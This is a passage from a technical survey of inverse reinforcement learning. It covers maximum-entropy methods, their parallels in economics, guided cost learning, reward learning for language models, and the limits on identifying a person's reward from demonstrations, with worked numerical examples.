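where f̃ is the observed feature expectations. This number is the same for everyone who matches f̃, so no such person can cause a greater loss. Any other predictor does worse against a person who really follows the maximum-causal-entropy policy, because the true probabilities always give the lowest average log loss.

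For the driver who averages half a turn per trip, the maximum-entropy probabilities of the routes with 0, 1 and 2 turns were 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. The average log loss is 0.90 whether the driver alternates between the first two routes or takes the first route on three trips in four and the third on the rest. An observer who had ruled out the third route would have a lower loss, 0.69, in the first case but an infinite loss in the second.

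The guarantee covers the worst case but does not ensure accurate predictions. If the driver always alternates between two routes, an observer who notices the habit can predict every trip, while the maximum-entropy predictor still has a loss of 0.90 each time. The guarantee also requires the right dynamics and accurate feature expectations, and it does not show whether θ is the person's real objective.

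Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared the two treatments of randomness on simulated games of pursuit and evasion. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1 that an attempted move would succeed. Each agent also had a positive or negative reward for sharing a square with each of the others. An evader would sometimes help its pursuer corner a more attractive target. For each of six sets of agents, the researchers trained both models on five 40-step games and tested them on one more. The causal model consistently gave better predictions, as measured by perplexity, which is based on log loss.

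A second test trained the model on five imperfect flights of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. The best controller for the recovered cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better, while maximum margin planning did poorly. The model's success is partly a mathematical consequence of matching the right quadratic features. The experiments support the argument about luck, but neither involved people, so they don't show how people respond to risk.

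### The same equations in economics

Economists had been using the soft Bellman recursion for more than twenty years. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each bus's engine. Zurcher had to weigh the cost of a new engine now against the cost of keeping an old one running, and Rust wanted to infer these costs from Zurcher's decisions. Economists call this kind of model *dynamic discrete choice*.

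If Zurcher always chooses the best action, two buses in the same state should get the same treatment, but in real data they do not always. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the researcher could not see. The reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random amount that Zurcher learns before choosing. If these amounts are independent across actions and over time, and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and a suitable scale, the average value of the best choice is V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), and the probability of choosing an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). These are the equations for maximum causal entropy, apart from the discount factor.

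This also answers an objection to the exponential formula for routes, that drivers cannot misjudge overlapping routes independently. Here each random amount belongs to a single step, so two routes that share a road also share its random amount. On a deterministic road network, this still gives the exponential formula for whole paths.

The entropy bonus also has a counterpart in the person's unseen reasons for choosing an action. Rawat and Rust's review shows that −ln P(a | s) is the average of ε(a) when the person chooses a. If Zurcher replaces engines of a certain age in only 1 per cent of months, his unseen reasons for doing so are worth 4.6 on average in the months when he does.

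Researchers in the two fields explain the randomness differently. In Rust's model, Zurcher never makes a mistake, and his choices look random only to the researcher. In inverse reinforcement learning, the usual explanation is that people choose with some randomness, and Rawat and Rust question why anyone would value the entropy of their own choices. We cannot tell from the choice data which explanation is right, but the answer matters if we want to help the person. In the gamble, V is 0.69 even though both actions have an average payoff of zero. If the person has unseen reasons that vary from day to day, being able to choose is worth 0.69 to them, but if the variation is error, removing one of the actions would not make them worse off.

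Rust assumes that the unseen reasons are independent over time. This is unlikely, because a mechanic who hears a worrying noise this month will probably hear it next month too. Economists have methods that allow for this dependence, but these methods take much more computation.

Rust estimated the costs with an outer search over candidate rewards and an inner loop that solved the recursion for each one, much as most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms do. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to estimate the reward without solving the planning problem again for every candidate. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values, so with enough data we can estimate these differences directly from how often people choose each action.

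Economists also separate what people want from what they believe. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey assumed that the person knows the true odds, which economists call *rational expectations*. Suppose someone takes the gamble between +3 and −3 on 91 per cent of occasions. No weight on money explains this under the soft Bellman recursion with the true odds. But if the person believes that the chance of winning is 88 per cent, the recursion gives this behaviour. Algorithms that learn from recorded transitions without modelling the dynamics have the same problem, because they too assume that the person believed the recorded odds.

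If we already know the reward, we can instead infer the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers want only to win the game. They could then estimate what each player believed about the chance of winning with different serves, and attributed poor choices of serve to mistaken beliefs.

The discount factor is another unknown. If Zurcher is willing to spend at most $9 this month to avoid a repair next month, the repair may cost $10 if his discount factor is 0.9, or $18 if it is 0.5. Economists often fix the discount factor in advance, but Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that the data can determine it under rational expectations and certain restrictions on the reward. In machine learning, the 2010 algorithm had a fixed number of steps and no discounting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning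 with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) recounts how Michael Bloem and Nicholas Bambos extended it in 2014 to discounted tasks with no fixed end. The recursion then has a single solution for any discount factor below 1, so the policy no longer depends on the time step.

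## Continuous motion and learned reward functions

The taxi algorithm could visit every road in Pittsburgh and add up the paths. A robot arm has no such list of states, because its joints can take any angle and speed within a range. The partition function becomes an integral over every possible motion:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(reward of τ) dτ

For most rewards and dynamics, nobody can calculate this integral exactly. The exact dynamic programme would need a grid of states, and an arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds. With ten values for each, the grid has 10¹⁴ states. Researchers have mainly approximated the integral near the demonstration or estimated it from a sample of motions.

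### A Gaussian around the demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, took the first approach. They assumed known, deterministic dynamics, so the starting state and the list of controls u determine the whole motion and its total reward R(u). For any other list of controls ũ, they replaced the reward with a second-order expansion around the demonstration:

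R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

Here g is the gradient of the reward at the demonstration, and H is the table of its second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves. If the reward curves downwards in every direction, its exponential is a Gaussian, or bell curve, and the integral of a Gaussian has a simple formula. Dividing the demonstration's exponentiated reward by this integral and taking logarithms gives

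ln P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln |−H| − (d/2) ln 2π

where d is the number of control values and |−H| is a determinant that grows as the peak gets steeper. The first term is zero if the demonstration is exactly at a peak of the reward and negative otherwise. A reward therefore fits well if it puts the demonstration near the top of a steep peak.

Suppose x starts at 5 and an expert adds a single push u to it, at a cost of q(5 + u)² + ru². This cost is quadratic, so the formula is exact. Pushes follow a bell curve centred on −5q/(q + r) with variance 1/(2(q + r)). If the expert makes pushes of −3.9, −4.0 and −4.1, the best fit is q = 60 and r = 15. Pushes of −3, −4 and −5 give q = 0.6 and r = 0.15. The average push determines the ratio of the weights, and the spread determines their scale.

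The gradient methods for recorded trajectories had to fix one weight in advance, because setting all the weights to zero satisfied their equations. They also could not distinguish a maximum of the reward from a minimum. The curvature term, ln |−H|, deals with both problems. It is minus infinity when all the weights are zero, because the reward is then flat, and the Gaussian formula does not apply if the demonstration lies at a minimum. To find starting weights for which the formula applies, Levine and Koltun added an artificial feature that gives every reward downward curvature, then reduced its weight to zero during fitting.

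As with the gradient methods, the demonstration needs to be only *locally optimal*, meaning that no small change would improve it. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a roundabout route. Under the exact formula, the better route adds a large amount to Z and makes the driver's route improbable, so the fitted weights may change to make the detour look attractive. The Gaussian covers only small variations on the route driven, so the better route does not affect the weights. But if the driver did choose the best route, the method learns nothing from the routes the driver passed up.

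In a simulated navigation task with locally optimal examples, Levine and Koltun's method converged to the correct policy. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a grid did not, regardless of the number of examples. On a simulated arm, the grid became unmanageable with more than two links. Levine and Koltun's method also learned rewards for different driving styles from people using a simulator. The reward learned for an aggressive style led to an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the human driver. For tailgating, the average speed was 97.5 km/h with the learned reward and 115.3 km/h for the human driver.

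Because H records how each control affects all later states, this loss scores the whole trajectory. Researchers later used the same approximation to learn from physical corrections to a robot's motion.

### Guided cost learning

The Gaussian formula requires derivatives of the dynamics, which are hard to obtain for a gripper sliding a plate into a rack. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, instead estimated Z from trajectories that the robot itself produced. Their loss is

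average of c(τ) over demonstrations + ln [average of exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ) over samples]

where c(τ) is the cost of a whole trajectory and q(τ) is the probability density with which the robot's current policy produces it. The second term estimates ln Z. Dividing by q corrects for the policy's habits: a motion that the policy produces ten times as often counts a tenth as much each time.

The gradient of the loss is the average gradient of the demonstrations' costs minus a weighted average of the gradients of the samples' costs, with weights exp(−c(τ))/q(τ). An update therefore lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples.

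The three routes with 0, 1 and 2 turns can illustrate one update. The driver averaged 0.5 turns, and the best-fitting cost per turn was 0.834. Suppose the current cost per turn is 0.693, so each turn halves exp(−c), and the sampling policy takes the routes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Four samples from this policy have 0, 0, 1 and 2 turns.

| Turns in sample | exp(−c) | q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
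| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The weights average 1.75, which is the true value of Z, and the weighted average number of turns is 4/7, or 0.571. The gradient is 0.5 − 0.571 = −0.071, so a step of size 1 raises the cost of a turn to 0.764. If we had not divided by q, the average would have been 0.364 turns and the cost would have fallen to 0.557, away from the right answer. Some earlier methods left out this correction, and Finn and colleagues showed that leaving it out makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent.

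Four samples are enough for three routes, but a random policy on a real arm might never produce a good motion. The best policy for sampling produces each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)), which makes all the weights equal. Finding it means solving the forward problem, so guided cost learning approaches it gradually. After each cost update, a limited reinforcement learning step improves the policy under the new cost while keeping it random. The robot then makes new attempts, which supply the next samples and a local model of the dynamics.

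Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise, training could keep lowering the cost of motions that appeared only in the demonstrations, and the estimate of Z would not rise to offset it.

The method was tested on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task given by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The comparison method also estimates Z from samples but does not improve its sampling policy.

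| Task | Comparison method | Guided cost learning | New policy trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

In the middle column, the robot kept learning the cost while it practised with the dish or cup in a new position. In the last column, it reused a cost it had already learned, and its success rate at pouring fell to 34 per cent. This weakens the argument that a learned objective transfers better than a policy. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that for complex skills, the cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

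### The adversarial form

A *generative adversarial network* trains two models against each other. A generator produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an item is real. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to this kind of training if the discriminator has the form

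D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

The policy is the generator, and D(τ) is the probability that trajectory τ came from the expert. The discriminator also learns Z, whose best value is the same sampling estimate as before. When the policy matches the expert, D is one half for every trajectory.

This discriminator also classifies whole trajectories, whereas two other widely used methods, GAIL (Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, 2016) and AIRL (Justin Fu and colleagues, 2017), train the discriminator on individual steps.

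### Neural networks in place of features

Guided cost learning used a neural network for the cost, with the robot's state as input. With a simpler cost that had no hidden layers, the robot never poured the almonds successfully. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown how to fit such a network when the exact dynamic programme is feasible. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

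Σ (observed visits − expected visits) × (gradient of the state's reward)

where the sum runs over all states and the last factor is with respect to the network's weights. The forward and backward passes supply the visits, and backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, supplies the last factor. For a linear reward, that factor is the state's list of features, which gives Ziebart and colleagues' gradient. The expected visits still come from the distribution over whole paths, so the loss still scores whole trajectories.

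One test used a grid of red and blue squares. A square's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine squares in its neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum can represent this, because in a weighted sum each extra blue square always changes the reward by the same amount. The network reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. On an easier test, it needed more demonstrations than a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between examples.

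When the reward is a neural network, the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the weights. Suppose the reward for a turn is a × b, where a and b are weights in two successive layers. The best value in the three-route example, −0.834, results from a = 1 and b = −0.834, and also from a = −1 and b = 0.834. Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are zero, so the reward for a turn is zero and the model fits the trips less well. A concave function cannot be lower between two maxima than it is at them. The gradient at the halfway point is also zero, so gradient ascent starting there would not change the weights.

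Network rewards are also harder to interpret than linear ones. In the linear model, the ratio of two weights gave the number of seconds a driver would spend to avoid a left turn. No such ratio can be read from a network's thousands of weights, and the trade-off can change from one state to the next. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having a language model write candidate rewards as computer code, which people can read and check.

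### Updating the reward after each observation

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who has to infer an opponent's objective while the opponent is still acting. Guided cost learning is awkward here because its loss contains the logarithm of an average, so the effect of each sample depends on all the others. Ghanem and colleagues proved that, if the costs and sampling densities stay within fixed limits, this loss is never greater than the following difference plus a term that does not depend on the current weights:

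average cost of demonstrations − average cost of samples

Each new observation simply adds a term to this difference, so the computer can update the weights without storing earlier data:

new θ = old θ − P × (gradient of observed cost − gradient of sampled cost)

The matrix P summarises the curvature of the loss so far and sets the step size. If the sampling policy already matches the current cost, guided cost learning gives all samples equal weight and the two losses have the same gradient. If the policy does not yet match the cost, the simpler loss does not correct for the mismatch.

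Ghanem and colleagues compared the methods on simulated control tasks, using one expert trajectory for each task and repeating the training 12 times. They scaled the true reward so that the expert scored 1. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, their method averaged 0.50 and guided cost learning averaged −0.23, although the results varied widely between runs. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, their method averaged 0.803 and the best alternative averaged 0.799. These scores average over all the training episodes, so they partly measure how fast each method learned. All the methods used the same short-horizon planner in place of their usual reinforcement learning.

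In another test, a moving target had to infer the objective of a radar that was chasing it. A radar controlled by the inferred reward scored 925 on the original radar's true objective, compared with 423 when guided cost learning inferred the reward. The networks were small, with at most 128 hidden units, because P has an entry for every pair of weights.

The derivation treats each term as a trajectory, but the algorithm processes the expert's trajectory one step at a time, so the loss scores single steps. The planner that produces the samples still plans 10 to 85 steps ahead.

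Other methods leave out the partition function Z and can infer the wrong objective as a result. If every drive home passes the roundabout outside the office, passing it is no evidence that the driver wanted to go there. Dividing by Z corrects for this because Z is large for a goal that most paths reach anyway. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* that one existing method systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy because it lacks this correction. They avoid computing Z by training a network to infer the goal directly from a demonstrated trajectory.

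### Rewards from written demonstrations

Writing text is also a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics add that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a language model on demonstrations, makes each token of the expert's response more probable. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that this is a special case of maximum-entropy IRL.

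The proof uses the soft Bellman recursion. Each token leads to exactly one next state, so the intermediate values of V cancel over a response, as they did along a route:

Σ ln P(a | s) = total reward − V(prompt)

V(prompt) is ln Z, where Z is summed over all possible responses, so the right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the whole response under the exponential formula. The loss is a sum over single tokens, but it depends on the likelihood of the whole response. Training doesn't require computing Z, because the network's next-token probabilities already add up to 1. The result assumes no discounting and no penalty on the size of the reward.

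Many rewards are consistent with the same model, including the log-probability of each token. Using this log-probability as the reward favours short responses, because every extra token adds a negative number. Li and colleagues therefore used as the reward the log-probability under the fully fine-tuned model minus the log-probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further by reinforcement learning on this reward. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' responses to AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions, with those of the models that were only fine-tuned. The table shows how often it preferred the new responses, with ties counting as half. In the last column, the model received the same total reward all at once at the end of each response.

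| Model | Reward for each token | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% |

Rewarding each token worked better for all four models, but the difference was large only for Mistral. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a correct 1.2 to 2.2 in an overtime pay calculation, and the reward was low at the wrong digit. The results show that the reward is useful for training, but not that it describes what the writers wanted. The reward is higher for tokens that became more probable in the second half of fine-tuning, so the gains may come from pushing the model further in the same direction.

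*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts guided cost learning to mathematical and coding problems. Its network assigns a reward to each token, but the sampling weights, exp(reward)/probability, apply to whole responses. The algorithm also uses a separate score for whether the final answer is correct, so it does not rely on demonstrations alone. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the learned rewards for individual steps over the response, while *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) gives one learned reward to the completed answer.

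*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) returns to named features, describing each whole response by eight numbers, including its length, its topics and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple discriminator learns which combinations distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses. After supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 for adults and children, a 3-billion-parameter model beat its original version in 79.0 per cent of comparisons that were not ties. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8 per cent, but training on that reward without fine-tuning first achieved only 72.1 per cent. People can inspect the weight on each feature, but the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings come from another language model, and how it produces them is much harder to inspect.

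## What demonstrations cannot determine

A learned reward can reproduce the demonstrations and still differ from the demonstrator's actual reward. Even unlimited demonstrations would leave part of the reward unknown. Real datasets are also small, and the demonstrator may not choose in the way the learner assumes. How much the difference in rewards matters depends on whether we want to predict people, imitate them, or act for them in changed conditions.

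### Moving a reward along a path

Suppose a person starts at A and can go left to B or right to C, where the trip ends. Going left earns 0 and reaching B earns 4, while going right earns 3 and reaching C earns 0. A learner might credit the 4 to going left instead of to reaching B.

| | Going left | Going right | At B | At C | Total via B | Total via C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
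| Learned reward | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The two rewards give the same totals, so under the exponential formula both send the person left on 73 per cent of trips, and no one can tell them apart from demonstrations, however many there are. But if the left road is later diverted to a dead end worth nothing, the true reward is 3 for going right and 0 for going left, and the person now goes right on 95 per cent of trips. The learned reward still favours left by 4 to 3, and each time the learner goes left it gets 0 instead of 3.

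Moving reward along a path like this is an example of *potential shaping*. We choose any number φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average φ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and the average is over the possible next states. In the example, γ is 1, φ(B) is 4 and every other potential is zero. A path gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so the change to its total depends only on where it started. The extra term in Suga's costs for the cart worked in the same way.

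Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how much freedom this leaves. In the soft Bellman recursion, the logarithm of an action's probability is Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = ln P(a | s) + V(s) − γ × average V(s′)

Perfect data would give us P(a | s) but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. With ten states and three actions, for example, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The values of V supply the other ten.

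Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. When the starting distribution and dynamics are fixed, two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and changes to states and actions that are never reached. Someone who follows the exponential formula tries every action occasionally, so the unreached states are those that no sequence of actions can reach. The dead end was one of these states, so changing its reward would not have changed the distribution over trajectories.

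The learner went wrong in the example because it credited the 4 to going left instead of to arriving at B. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, provided we calculate the added amount from the state actually reached. Going left would then lose its 4 as soon as it stopped leading to B. But in the demonstrations, going left and arriving at B always happened together, so the demonstrations give no evidence about which one earned the reward.

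Fewer shaping changes are possible when the reward depends on a short list of features. If each action has one result, the only weights we cannot determine are those on features, or combinations of features, whose total is the same on every possible path. Suppose a driver likes heading north. Every route from the office to home covers the same net distance north, so we cannot infer this preference from the driver's trips.

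### Watching the same reward in a second setting

A second setting can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Let d be the reward for going left minus the reward for going right, and let e be the reward at B minus the reward at C. The log odds of going left are then d + γe.

A person with γ = 1 goes left on 73 per cent of trips, so d + e = 1. If a second person with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 goes left on only 27 per cent of trips, then d + 0.5e = −1. Together, the equations give e = 4 and d = −3, which are the true differences. Changing the roads so that both led to C would also reveal d. The later rewards would cancel, and the first person would go right on 95 per cent of trips, which again gives d = −3.

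Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, can determine the whole reward up to a constant, and they gave a precise test of whether two settings differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses two and three experts who share a reward, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying that reward when two experts differ only in their discount factors.

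In practice, the settings must also differ enough for the estimates to be stable. If the second person's discount factor were 0.99, the logarithm of the odds would be 0.96. An observer who measured 0.92 instead would conclude that e is 8, twice its true value, even though the measured share of left turns would be off by less than one percentage point.

We can get similar information from a single person who faces a deadline. With one move left, the person at A compares only the immediate rewards and usually goes right. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour over a finite horizon can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, we know the reward for the final state, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

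All these calculations require the right discount factors. If we assumed 1 and 0.8 for the two people above, we would get e = 10 and d = −9, which fits their choices perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in a toy domain with two experts, where every pair of discount factors tried had a reward that reproduced both policies. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. When the researchers used all the experts in each of their test domains, only the true discount factors fit.

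### Learning from limited data

Even a reward that is identifiable in principle takes data to estimate. In the three-route example, the driver averaged half a turn per trip and the best weight on turns was −0.834. The number of turns has a variance of 0.48 under the model, so the standard error of the weight after n trips is roughly 1/√(0.48n), or 0.14 after 100 trips and 0.07 after 400.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a general version of this result. With high probability, the squared error in the weights and the shortfall in average log-likelihood relative to the best possible weights both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier analyses guaranteed only 1/√n for the fit to the expert's behaviour. Making that guarantee ten times tighter now takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred. When the outcome of each action is certain and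 the model is correct, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features, that the learner can plan with the true dynamics, and that every weight affects behaviour. It also measures errors in the weights by how much they change behaviour, so a weight with little effect can still be badly wrong. For example, if the number of turns had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.48, the standard error of its weight after 100 trips would be 1.

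The 1/n rate holds even if no weights describe the expert correctly. In that case, more data brings the estimate closer to the model's best-fitting weights, but those weights still do not represent the expert's true reward.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studied one long recording of N steps instead of separate trajectories. Their method estimates the expert's policy, then selects the reward with the smallest average square among all those that fit this policy. This gives the learner a definite target, but they say it does not remove the ambiguity among these rewards.

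If a fixed number of parameters can describe the policy, the squared error falls roughly as 1/N. If we know only that the Q-values vary smoothly with the state, it falls roughly as

N^(−2m/(2m + d))

where m measures smoothness and d is now the number of state variables. With m = 2 and four state variables, halving the squared error takes four times as much data. With 14 variables, such as the angles and speeds of a seven-jointed arm, it takes about 23 times as much. Belomestny and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this cost without stronger assumptions. Their upper bounds assume a finite set of actions, a known discount factor, a known level of randomness in the expert's choices, and a process that quickly forgets its starting state.

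### Separating goals from biases

So far we have assumed that we know how the person turns a reward into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They model a person as a reward and a *planner*, meaning any rule that turns a reward into a policy.

A driver who joins the same queue every morning may dislike queues but plan only one junction ahead. A driver who likes queues and plans perfectly would do the same, and so would one who cares about nothing and follows a habit. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the driver in more cities need not resolve this ambiguity, though it could resolve the ambiguity due to potential shaping.

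One way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. By this measure, the habit explanation is close to the simplest possible. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the driver's behaviour, and the habit explanation adds only a few instructions to a description of that behaviour.

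The same measure cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the correct explanation and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. These results depend on a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation of a person is much more complex than the habit explanation. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They support this conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational.

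The theorem allows planners that nobody would attribute to a real person, so it proves that we need some assumption about how people plan, but not that the assumption has to be strong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*, and suggest that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate say that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and set out to find exactly which errors each model is robust to. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even mild errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

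In the left-right example, if we overestimate how consistent the person is, the inferred differences in reward all shrink by the same factor and the best route stays the same. A mistake about the discount factor can change which route we infer is best. The person with a discount factor of 0.5 usually goes right, through C, although the route through B has the higher total reward. If we assumed a discount factor of 1, we would infer that the route through C is better by 1, when it is actually worse by 1.

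### Assuming less about the demonstrator

Including particular biases in the model can reduce these errors. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This approach requires a list of possible biases, although the simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest that the strengths assumed for them need not be exact.

Another way is to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) started with a flexible planner close to the Boltzmann model and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. This starting point favours explanations in which people roughly pursue their goals. They also considered training the planner on tasks where the reward is already known. For example, we could pay drivers to minimise travel time, observe their mistakes, and use what we learn to interpret their ordinary trips. This works only if the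 drivers make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, instead of modelling the mistakes. They keep every reward that satisfies all the limits, which gives a *feasible reward set* rather than a single estimate.

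In the driver example, the cost of a left turn was between 30 and 80 seconds if both choices were optimal. If each could be up to a minute worse than optimal, taking the main road instead of the back streets requires only that 12 + c ≤ 10 + 5c + 1, and the range widens to between 15 and 100 seconds.

Adding demonstrators can shrink the feasible set of rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues proved two guarantees that this set comes close to the set of rewards under which an unseen optimal demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal. One applies when a mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is nearly optimal. The other applies even without near-optimal behaviour, provided that the demonstrators are varied enough to rule out every seriously wrong reward and their limits are nearly exact. They also constructed datasets on which the feasible set comes arbitrarily close to the target,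 while a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method keep a fixed error.

These guarantees hold only if the limits are true. Suppose a left turn really costs the driver 18 seconds, or 0.3 minutes. The main road then costs 12.3 minutes, against 11.5 for the back streets. A limit of one minute keeps the true value in the set, but a limit of zero excludes it. A loose enough limit allows every reward. The limits are therefore normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and must come from outside the demonstrations. Limits that are too strict may leave no left-turn cost that fits all the driver's trips, which at least reveals a mistake. Some robots use a similar check to detect corrections that fit none of the rewards they consider.

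Even with correct limits, the general method allows a reward that is the same everywhere, so a learner that has to act needs another rule for choosing among the allowed rewards.

### Predicting, imitating and acting in changed conditions

Much of this ambiguity does not affect prediction in the original setting. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping give the same probabilities, and all of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations reproduce the same behaviour. Prediction accuracy depends on the amount of data and how well the model fits.

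The same applies to imitation if we are content to copy the person's mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare inverse reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning and find the same 1/n rate for comparable models when actions have deterministic results. The choice between them then depends on whether the reward or the policy is easier to describe, as Osa and colleagues also suggested. A learner meant to outperform its teacher has to identify which actions were mistakes, and this requires assumptions about how the teacher plans.

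The main reason to recover a reward is to act or predict in changed conditions, which is also where a wrong reward does the most harm. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high, with too little past variation to show directly what a tax cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated consumers' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax could make most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

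Some changes are safe despite potential shaping. Suppose we add a toll to the left road and know that it lowers the person's reward by 2. The route through B then totals 2 under both the true and the learned reward, so going right is now better under both. Closing a road is also safe, because the remaining paths still have the same totals under both rewards. The two rewards can rank the routes differently when an existing action starts to lead somewhere else, as it did with the dead end.

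In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how inferred rewards transfer to new dynamics. They assume that the expert follows the soft Bellman recursion in the original environment. To choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior, they fix the average reward in each state under a reference policy. Economists often do this by setting the reward of one action to zero.

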